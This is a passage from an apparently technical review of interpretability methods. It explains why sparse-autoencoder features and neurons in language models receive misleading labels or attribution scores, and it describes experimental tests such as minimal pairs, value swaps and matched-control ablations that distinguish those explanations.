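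Another high-ranking feature seemed to work against the task. It promoted small numbers for any starting year below 27. Its top-activating passages came from academic citations, legal documents and technical specifications, where it fired just before numbers under 31. Goodfire suggests that it may detect contexts where a small number comes next. A label such as "legal documents" would leave this out, but correcting the label wouldn't make the feature helpful here. Goodfire ranked its features using a single prompt, and acknowledges that averaging over several might remove some of these distracting features.

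### Grammar and lists

Features for grammar are especially easy to mislabel because the passages that activate them can be about anything. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses a verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is nearer. In outline, the model does the following:

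1. Early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Boundary features detect the start of the clause that separates the subject from its verb, here at the word "that".
3. At the end of the clause, attention brings the information about the subject forward.
4. Later features promote singular or plural verb forms.

The boundary features also respond to phrases that aren't relative clauses. Marks and colleagues found that the circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" shared more than 85% of its features with the first circuit. Many of these features detected both "that" and "near". If a feature were labeled "relative pronouns" because all the passages used to label it happened to contain relative clauses, the label would be too narrow, and the feature would seem irrelevant when it fired on "near".

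This account covers only part of the computation. Marks and colleagues kept the circuit for relative clauses small enough to annotate by hand (86 units), and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

Even careful readers can mislabel features. In the same project, Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features, and noticed that these readers often named a topic, such as "text about politics", when the pattern was grammatical, such as plural nouns. A plural-noun feature should rank high when a model chooses between "is" and "are", but it would seem irrelevant if it were labelled "politics".

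Marks and colleagues also found features that help the model continue a numbered list. Some features in layer 3 perform succession, moving from one item to the next, for many different numbers and letters. These combine with narrower features that respond to a particular number in a repeated context. The strongest result in layer 5 was a feature that turns 3 into 4 in sequences such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3". Bible verses are also numbered in sequence, so a succession feature could plausibly be labeled "Bible verses" if the corpus contains a lot of scripture.

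### Copying and rule-following

The feature operations described so far each favour a particular kind of output, such as numbers ending in 5, but some operations have no typical output. In a July 2026 paper, Hoang and colleagues described these using a distinction borrowed from programming. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as facts about Paris, while pointer-like features support an operation on whatever item the prompt supplies, such as copying a word that appeared earlier.

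They used five tasks to find features of each kind in Gemma-2-2B.

| Task | What the model has to do | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and give the word that followed it | The prompt |
| Word Content | Spot trigger words among distractors and give the word that the prompt has paired with them | The prompt |
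| PrOntoQA | Apply an invented rule, such as "Every storpist is a stopin" | The prompt |
| Token Translation | Translate a word after seeing several examples | The prompt and stored knowledge |
| RAVEL | Name the country in which a city lies | Stored knowledge |

Hoang and colleagues wrote 50,000 examples for each of the first four tasks, using 1,000 different sets of instructions or demonstrations. They kept features that were active at the final position on at least 90% of the examples and were consistently active across the sets. This rule favours features tied to the operation, since no particular word appears in 90% of the prompts. It left between 4 and 78 features, depending on the task and the type of SAE.

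To check that the features mattered, they ablated each group together and measured accuracy on questions that the model had originally answered correctly. They also ablated 20 matched control groups with the same number of features and similar frequency and strength of activation. These are the results for one type of SAE, called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active:

| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy after ablation | Average accuracy after ablating controls |
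|---|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Token Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Removing nine features out of about 65,000 reduced accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy started at 100% because the test includes only questions that the model had answered correctly, so any change could only lower it. The same limit applied when the control features were removed, but accuracy then fell by only about 6 percentage points. Since the controls were about as active as the nine features, the amount of activation removed is unlikely to explain the difference.

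The choice of SAE also affects how clearly these groups stand out. With all three types of SAE that Hoang and colleagues tested, ablating the selected features hurt performance more than ablating the controls on every task. But with a standard ReLU SAE, accuracy on Word Content was still 76.5% after ablating 25 selected features, compared with 93.4% after ablating the controls.

Some features were selected for more than one task. With the TopK SAE, the overlap between the groups for Literal Sequence Copying and Word Content implies that four of the five copying features were also among the nine for Word Content. None of the features selected for the first four tasks were also selected for RAVEL.

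Hoang and colleagues compared the effects of 239 pointer-like features across contexts. The features came from the three SAE types, and a feature was counted again if it appeared for another task. For 159 of them, the changes in the logits fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. They classified 74 of the other 80 as diffuse, meaning the changes were scattered across many directions. Only three had a consistent effect in one direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions.

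Scattered effects are consistent with copying, because the word to be copied changes with the prompt. A label based on the feature's average effects would therefore be uninformative. A label based on its top-activating passages might describe an incidental topic, such as the subject of lists in which copying is common. So an important feature can have a label that seems irrelevant, whether the label is based on its triggers or its effects.

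Value-like features had somewhat more regular effects. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of those with enough data had effects confined to a few directions. The comparison with pointer-like features isn't quite fair because the selection methods differ. With the ReLU SAE, the method for RAVEL selected 12,900 features, almost a fifth of the dictionary, and it seems unlikely that so many encode facts about countries. The study also covers only one layer of one small model. Its evidence that effects vary with context is stronger than its evidence for two distinct kinds of feature.

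### Neurons that regulate confidence

Other units have no topic because they change how confident the model is in its answer, whatever the answer is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

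These neurons were puzzling at first. Their output weights are large, which suggests that they matter, but the directions they write to have almost no direct effect on the logits. The explanation lies in the normalisation step just before the output, which divides the final activation vector by a measure of its own size. Leaving out some details, the logits are

logits = U x / s(x)

where x is the final vector, s(x) is its size, and U is the matrix that converts it to logits. Suppose a neuron adds a vector n for which Un is almost zero. The new logits are approximately

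U x / s(x + n)

The numerator hasn't changed, but the denominator, s, has grown, so every logit shrinks by the same proportion. If s rises from 10 to 12.5, every logit falls to 0.8 of its former value. Two tokens with logits of 4 and 2 would then have logits of 3.2 and 1.6. The odds in favour of the first token would drop from about 7.4 to 1 to about 5 to 1, but it would still be the model's top choice.

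Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting neurons to their average activations, once letting the normalisation change in response and once holding s constant. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the effect was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, holding s constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. An attribution method that ignores changes in the normalisation will therefore miss much of these neurons' effect.

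One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence, which makes predictions slightly worse when the model is right but prevents very large errors when it is confidently wrong. For example, after the letters "Mes", the model gave a high probability to "otherapy", which was incorrect, and the neuron reduced the penalty.

The same neuron is active when text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each twice in a row. The model became much more confident the second time, since it could copy what came before. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Ablating the attention heads that detect repetition reduced the neuron's activation, which supports the idea that it responds to repetition rather than to a subject.

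An entropy neuron could easily get a topical label, since some text is more repetitive or predictable than other text. Scripture is widely quoted, so a neuron that fires when the model predicts the next word with high confidence could have Bible verses among its top-activating passages. This is speculation, but it would explain why a neuron unrelated to verse numbers might be labeled "Bible verses".

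The neuron's apparent influence on the decimals prompt would also be misleading, because the neuron contributes no information about which number is larger. Let y again be the log-probability of "9.8" minus that of "9.11", and suppose the neuron shrinks the logits to 0.8 of their size. If y would be 1.0 without the neuron, it becomes 0.8, and the neuron seems to favour the wrong answer. If y would be −1.0, it becomes −0.8, and the neuron seems to favour the right one.

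Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, which they call token frequency neurons. These raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the model's prediction towards or away from the overall distribution of token frequencies. When the model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble that distribution. The tokens that such a neuron promotes might all be rare or all be common, with no shared meaning.

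### Features that fire on much of the text

SAEs contain general-purpose units too. Most SAE features fire rarely, but some, which researchers call dense, fire on 10–50% of tokens. Top-activating passages are a particularly poor guide to dense features, because they show only a few extreme cases of something that is active much of the time. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) asked whether dense features reflect something in the model or a fault in SAE training, in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

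Researchers removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. Dense features therefore seem to depend on particular directions in the model's own activations. They also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because an SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so it takes two features to represent both directions along a line.

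Sun and colleagues identified six kinds:

| Kind | What the features track or do |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input |
| Context-binding | The main idea in the current passage, whatever that is |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the logits, some of which regulate confidence |
| Alphabet | Promote or hold back next tokens that start with a particular letter |
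| Meaningful-word | Presence of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" |
| PCA | The direction along which the activations vary most |

Position features are common in early layers. Sun and colleagues found them by comparing the activations along each dense feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the input. Inserting extra line breaks did not affect the paragraph features, so these apparently track real paragraph boundaries. Dense alphabet features appear only at the end of the model. One, for instance, promotes or suppresses tokens that begin with "R", and the passages that activate it need not share a topic.

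Some nullspace features work the same way as entropy neurons. Ablating one pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and the effect shrank considerably when the researchers held the normalisation constant. Others had hardly any effect on entropy, and their function is unclear.

Context-binding features are the hardest to label. In one passage, one of a pair of layer 12 features seemed to track facts about a casino, and the other seemed to track the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two features seemed to track healthcare and a press conference, so a label based on the first passage would be useless for the second.

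Sun and colleagues tested this by amplifying each member of a pair and having another language model judge which of the two ideas the resulting text resembled. When the judge was given examples from the same passage, it rated the result unclear in only 2–5% of cases for the pairs that responded best. With examples from other passages, this rose to 53–80%. A fixed topical label clearly doesn't describe these features, though they might have a general meaning that nobody has identified.

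The six kinds account for less than half of the dense features, and most of the analysis concerns one model. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of ordinary features. So a feature that fires on a large share of text may not do a useful general job.

### Reuse and spurious influence

A shared feature can have a legitimate influence on one task and a spurious influence on another. Its influence is legitimate if the right answer should depend on what the feature contributes. In the *Polymer* citation, the 6+9 feature contributes the last digit of the publication year, which depends on the volume number and the journal's founding year. This influence is legitimate even if the feature's label mentions something else.

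The gender features in Marks and colleagues' profession classifier, by contrast, shouldn't affect its answer, because changing "he" to "she" in a biography doesn't change the person's profession. These features are also useful for other tasks, such as choosing pronouns, but that doesn't justify their influence on the classifier.

This suggests testing a puzzling feature by varying the concept it is supposed to represent while keeping fixed everything that determines the right answer. If the answer changes because of the feature, the feature's influence is spurious. Its influence is probably legitimate if its contribution changes only when the right answer does, as with the last digit of a year.

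Whether a feature helps on a single prompt is a poor guide to whether it is spurious. The 4 + 5 features push towards "9" when the answer is 27, but the model cannot reach 27 without them. An entropy neuron reduces confidence in many correct answers, but it also helps to avoid confident mistakes. And a spurious feature can improve accuracy as long as the accidental pattern it relies on holds.

Some cases don't fit neatly on either side. The hypothetical feature that compares the whole numbers after a separator would order dates and version numbers correctly but decimals incorrectly. The operation itself would be legitimate, and the error would be that the feature activates on decimals.

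## High scores produced by the measurement

A feature can rank near the top of an attribution list even though removing it would hardly change the answer. Its label may then be accurate, and looking for a link between Bible verses and decimals would waste effort. A large measured effect can also come from how an SAE divided up the activations rather than from any concept.

### Where the straight line fails

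A gradient score takes the slope at the feature's current activation and extends it all the way to the baseline. This overstates the effect if the output levels off on the way down. Suppose the feature "Bible verses" has an activation a of 2.0 and affects the answer only through one later neuron, which stays at zero until a reaches 1.8:

contribution to y = 5 × max(0, a − 1.8)

At a = 2.0 the contribution is 1.0 and the slope is 5, so the score is 2.0 × 5 = 10. But setting the feature to zero lowers y by only 1.0. A second feature, "decimal fractions", might also have an activation of 2.0, with a constant slope of 2. Its score is 4, and zeroing it lowers y by 4. The list would rank "Bible verses" well above "decimal fractions", although zeroing "decimal fractions" has four times the effect on y.

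Saturation at the current activation has the opposite effect. Suppose the logits of "9.8" and "9.11" would be equal without a feature, and the feature, at its activation of 2.0, raises the logit of "9.8" by 6. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "9.8" rises from 0.5 to 0.9975. By then the probability has almost stopped rising, so the gradient score is only 0.015, but zeroing the feature would lower the probability by 0.4975, more than 30 times as much. Features like this rank too low, and less important ones take their places.

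Integrated gradients get both cases right because they average the slope over the whole path. In the first example, the slope is 5 for a tenth of the path and zero for the rest, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0.

### How well the scores match real interventions

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues compared gradient estimates with real interventions in eight models in *RelP* (2025). The task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue a sentence such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped, they copied activations from one prompt into the other and measured the change in the logit difference between the two names. They correlated these changes with the estimates from attribution patching and from their own method, relevance patching (RelP).

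| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Attribution patching | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| | RelP | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | Attribution patching | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| | RelP | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Attribution patching | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| | RelP | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attribution patching | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
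| | RelP | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

RelP changes only the model's backward pass. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. For an activation function of the form x × g(x), it also holds g(x) constant, which replaces the slope at x with the average slope between zero and x. This removes much of the error from curved functions, but not all of it. In the threshold example, RelP would still give "Bible verses" a score of 10, because the later neuron responds linearly above its threshold.

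The fit is poor for Qwen2-7B even with RelP. Its correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 mean the scores account for only 30–39% of the variance in the real effects. Qwen2-7B is by far the largest of the eight models, so the fit may get worse with size, but one model is not enough evidence to conclude that.

These results look worse than those of Guo and colleagues, who found that gradients nearly always gave the right sign for single SAE features. This may be partly because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole components, which is a larger change, and linear approximations are less reliable over larger changes. RelP should also miss much of the effect of entropy neurons, because it holds the normalisation constant.

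### The choice of baseline and output

Even an exact score depends on what the feature's activation is compared with. The invented figures below are for the decimals prompt, with "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.5?" as the contrasting prompt.

| Feature | Activation here | Average activation | Activation on contrasting prompt | Slope | Score against zero | Score against average | Score against contrasting prompt |
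|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on all text | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Two numbers with a separator | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 |
| The number 11 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

A different feature has the largest score under each baseline. With a zero baseline, a feature that is active on all text can score highest, and its label is likely to seem irrelevant to any particular task. An average baseline removes this feature. Using the contrasting prompt as the baseline also removes the separator feature, which helps show what distinguishes 9.11 from 9.5 but misleads anyone who wants to know everything that affects the answer.

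The choice of output matters just as much. Suppose a feature raises the logit of "9.8" by 2.0 and that of "9.11" by 1.9, perhaps because it promotes numbers in general. If y is the logit of "9.8" alone, the feature's effect is 2.0 and it may rank first. If y is the difference between the two logits, its effect is only 0.1. Arora et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. both used differences for this kind of task. However, a difference hides features that make the model answer with a number at all.

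### Important features that don't recur

A large ablation effect doesn't guarantee that an SAE feature represents a concept, even though ablation avoids the errors of a gradient. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. They ranked the features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

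In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in a second run, whereas only about 27 of 50 randomly picked features would. One would expect the reverse, since the features that matter most in the model should be the easiest to find again.

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the residual stream at a few tokens, often the first token. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE must reproduce this direction accurately to keep its error low, but it can do so in infinitely many ways.

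Suppose the activation vector has length 100 along PC1. One feature pointing along PC1 could reproduce it with an activation of 100. Two features, each tilted 60 degrees away from PC1 on opposite sides, could do it equally well:

| | Activation | Along PC1 | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 100 | 50 | +86.6 |
| Second feature | 100 | 50 | −86.6 |
| Sum | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The two features' sideways parts cancel, so they can point in any direction perpendicular to PC1, and that direction differs between training runs. Zeroing the first feature leaves the second one's sideways part uncancelled. The model then receives a vector with a component of −86.6 in a direction where the original had zero. This can do a lot of damage, even though neither feature represents anything in particular.

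Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the parts of the top 50 features that lie outside PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the affected models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the features entirely.

Labels for high-attribution features can be almost useless. In one test, a language model described GPT-2's 100 most important features, and a second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a feature from passages that didn't. The second model scored 0.47 on these features and 0.75 on randomly chosen ones, where guessing would score 0.5. When the two models swapped roles, the scores were closer, at 0.67 for the important features and 0.71 for the random ones.

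The problem varies greatly between models. The last column gives the result of the main correction, which trains the SAE on activations with PC1 removed and then adds the PC1 part back.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
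| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B is a milder case because its massive activations occur mainly at the special token that starts the input. Leaving out the first position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The two Gemma models don't show the problem when features are ranked by ablation. But when Delisle and Tan ranked features by activation times gradient, only 45.5% of the top 50 recurred in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one. A list of Gemma features based on gradient scores may therefore be much less reproducible than one based on ablation.

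The replacement value matters too. Delisle and Tan also ranked GPT-2's features by replacing each activation with a random value of the same feature. When the replacements included zeros, 4% of the top 50 recurred. When they replaced only nonzero activations and used only nonzero values, 83% did. Presumably the second method often leaves the cancelling features close to their usual strengths.

For an existing SAE, a simpler correction is to remove from the ranking any features that overlap noticeably with PC1. This excludes less than 4% of the active dictionary, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 features recur. Penalizing large activations during training also works, because the tilted pair in the example needs a total activation of 200, while the single feature needs only 100.

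The corrected lists are more useful as well as more stable. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five features from its top 50. With the original lists, the edits never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they dropped the features that overlap with PC1, the edits succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65% with either list.

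Even after the main correction, between a third and just over half of all SAE features still fail to recur, depending on the model. The rankings also come from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves. For public SAEs, they measured reconstruction error and found that PC1 distorted it very little in some collections, partly because of how the developers had normalised or filtered the activations. The "Bible verses" units in the Transluce experiment are neurons, which don't depend on SAE training.

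### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt, and how they led to the answer. If the graph omits the step that decided the answer, the remaining features can look more important than they are, or irrelevant to the task.

Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed when they build a graph, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer mainly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified the right year. They later found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed these were crucial. A similar gap could affect the decimals prompt if attention helps decide the comparison, as Sandoval's experiments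 suggest.

The graphs also contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These nodes influence features but have no label and no inputs. In one case, a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. For example, recognised names switch off Claude's "can't answer" features, so a graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, which activates them.

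The information the graphs do include is a reasonable but inexact guide to the model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. When the researchers disturbed the model and the graph's simplified copy of it in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

### Self-repair

A low ablation effect doesn't always mean that a high score was wrong. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This compensation, known as self-repair, can make a real contribution look small.

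The standard example is the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the model normally favours the right name by a logit margin of 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

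The backup heads are hard to find because they do little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much each head's ablation effect grew after removing the main heads. This ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based only on the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. A better answer on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the ablated feature was harmful. The Transluce result is harder to explain this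 way, because accuracy rose over 1,280 questions.

Some self-repair happens without any backup component. Removing a head's output usually makes the final activation vector shorter, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the remaining logits. If the divisor shrinks by 2% and the correct token's logit is 15, this adds back about 0.3 to that logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. The effect depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, ablation reduced the divisor on 91% of the tokens examined when they substituted an output from other text, and on all of them when they used zero.

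Other self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the one removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. When the main heads are removed, these two have less to suppress.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal λ in those neurons from its normal value of 1, through 0, to a full reversal at −1. The contribution of a later unit followed a straight line:

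contribution = own + γλ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The unit normally contributes −2, opposing the right verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes +1. The unit's response to the signal hasn't changed, even though it looks as if the unit is compensating for the signal's removal.

Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. They chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not apply to other features. Opposition also may not explain all self-repair. McDougall and colleagues found that some backup heads in the IOI task had no large negative effect beforehand and appeared to work differently.

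Opposing units can also make an attribution list misleading. A score that counts only a feature's direct effect on the output leaves out the effect of opposing units, so it can be high even when the feature's overall effect is small. An opposing unit gets a negative score on a correct answer, so readers can easily mistake it for a source of error.

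## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A high score and an irrelevant-looking label fit every explanation considered so far, but the explanations predict different results when someone changes the input or the feature. The table lists these predictions for a feature labelled "Bible verses" that scores high on the decimals prompt.

| Explanation | Passages from the whole activation range | Minimal pairs | Swapping in a value from another input | Ablation against matched controls | Second dictionary or training run |
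|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor label | One pattern throughout, but not the labelled one | Firing follows that pattern, with or without the Bible | Answer follows that pattern | Larger effect than controls | A similar feature returns |
| Several concepts in one unit | Different patterns at different strengths | Fires on verses and on something unrelated, but not on cases in between | Effect differs with the concept present | Larger effect than controls | The concepts may separate |
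| Operation shared by many tasks | Many topics, one operation | Fires wherever the task needs the operation | Answer changes as the operation predicts, whatever the topic | Larger effect than controls, on several tasks | A similar feature returns |
| Spurious influence | Scripture throughout | Firing rises with biblical associations, though the right answer stays the same | Answer changes although the right answer doesn't | Larger effect than controls, and helpful where the concept misleads | A similar feature returns |
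| Wrong score | No prediction | No prediction | Little change | No larger effect than controls | An artefact of one dictionary doesn't return |

No single test separates all five explanations. For instance, ablation can show that an attribution score is wrong, but it can't distinguish a poor label from a shared operation, and self-repair can hide a real effect.

### Reading the whole activation range

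Because a feature may fire only weakly on the prompt that raised the question, it needs reading across its whole range, as follows.

1. Record the feature's activation on the puzzling prompt.
2. Divide the range from zero to the feature's maximum into ten bands, and draw 20 passages from each.
3. Draw another 20 passages in which the activation is close to its value on the prompt.
4. Describe each group with the label hidden.
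5. Look for passages that fit the label but don't make the feature fire.

Suppose a feature's maximum activation is 12 and its activation on the decimals prompt is 1.5. If the passages near 12 are all scripture and those near 1.5 are mostly prices and measurements, the label doesn't describe the activations relevant to this prompt. The feature could still represent one broad concept or two separate ones, or the weaker activations could be interference from an overlapping direction.

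### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in only one respect. For the decimals, one can keep the characters "9.11" and change the word before them: "verse 9.11", "price 9.11", "date 9.11" and "version 9.11". Replacing the full stop with a colon in each phrase then separates the effect of the notation from the effect of the subject.

If the feature fires on both forms of the verse and on little else, it is tracking the subject. If it fires on all the phrases, it is tracking two numbers with a separator, and its label is too narrow. If it fires on verses and prices but not on dates or versions, it is more likely than before that the feature has two unrelated triggers, because no obvious single description covers that combination.

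Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, automated a search of this kind. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 SAE features that best distinguished reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest trigger words into the web text. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination, even though the text still contained no reasoning.

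They tested 248 of the remaining features with examples written by a language model. For each feature, the model tried to write text that contained no reasoning but raised the feature above half its maximum activation, and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature fell below 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on stock openings such as "Let's break down", but not when the same reasoning began differently.

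The test is severe because the model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. No feature passed, so it's unclear whether any SAE feature could. The counterexamples are still useful because they show what the label got wrong. To test the label "Bible verses", one would ask for scripture without citations and for citation-like numbers in text on other subjects.

### Swapping values

In a swap, researchers replace the feature's activation with its value on another input. This is a more specific test than ablation because the hypothesis has to predict the new answer, as in the experiment that changed the answer from 1995 to 1998.

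*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores such swaps in two ways. A swap might replace the feature values from a question about Paris with those from a question about Tokyo. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute, so that the model places Paris in Japan. The Isolation score measures whether other attributes, such as the city's language, stay the same.

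*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies similar checks to features for first names in a model that solves mathematical word problems. After a swap, the old name should disappear, the new one should appear, and the model should still solve the problem. The experimenters had to choose the new feature's strength and tried values from 10 to 500. Taking the value from a real input, as *RAVEL* does, avoids that choice and keeps the feature within its usual range.

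One could replace the feature's value on the decimals prompt with its value on "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.5?". If the feature encodes that the second number comes later in verse order, the swap should move the answer from 9.11 towards 9.8. If it only detects that a citation is present, its value should be about the same on both prompts, so the swap should have no effect.

### Matched controls

Removing any active feature disturbs a model a little. A matched control is a comparison set of features similar to the tested set in number, activity and size. If removing the two sets has different effects, the difference can't come from the amount removed.

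McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant topic, in 3.8% of responses it stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again more successfully. Zeroing 26 SAE features lowered the rate to 2.8%. With the same prompts and random seeds, the rate was 4.2% when they instead zeroed three other sets of 26 features, matched for how often and how strongly they fired.

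The drop from 3.8% to 2.8% is about 2.8 standard errors, given nearly 4,900 responses in each main condition and assuming the responses are independent. Ablation also reduced the rate by 30–45% on 20 new prompts. One weakness is that McKenzie and colleagues matched the control features to the 26 on ordinary responses, so the controls may have been less active than the 26 once steering began.

The result also shows that a control is weak evidence for a label. The team had called the 26 features "off-topic detectors", but about half fired more on text that stayed on topic. Ablating only that half reduced self-correction about as much as ablating the rest. The features do contribute to self-correction, but the name was wrong, and the team dropped it from the text of the paper.

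Removing a comparison set with the same number of features as the test set can still remove a different amount, because the features' vectors add together. Removing two features that contribute vectors of length 3 and 4 takes away a total of 7 if the vectors point the same way, but only 5 if they are at right angles. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore builds the comparison set by adding other features in random order until their combined vector is as long as the test set's, within a chosen tolerance.

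A separate test checks whether activation strength explains a feature's effect. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature tied to a single token with five controls of similar magnitude at the same positions. The single-token features did more damage than the controls, even in the quarter of cases with the weakest activations. They scored 0.27–0.43 in that quarter and 0.69–0.83 in the strongest quarter, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the single-token feature always has the larger effect.

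How impressive a result looks also depends on the choice of control. In an experiment from *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating the 16 features best aligned with a probe changed the model's response to 6.8% of statements, about ten times the 0.7% for random features. But ablating 16 features chosen for both alignment and a strong gradient changed the response to 12.1%, so the best-aligned features were far from the most influential set.

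Accuracy alone can miss the effect of an ablation. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied SAE features for particular names in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model favoured the right name by an average of 3.73 logits. Ablating a feature reduced this margin by about 0.7, a clear effect but rarely enough to change the answer. Even with 15 such features ablated, the model was right on 98% of prompts.

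The two runs should also differ only in the ablation. Hoang and colleagues point out that if a tool replaces the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the comparison run needs the same replacement. Otherwise the measured effect includes the SAE's error.

### Ablation specificity

A large effect may still be indiscriminate. In a July 2026 audit of SAE features, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this with ablation specificity:

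specificity = drop in the target output / average absolute change in the other outputs

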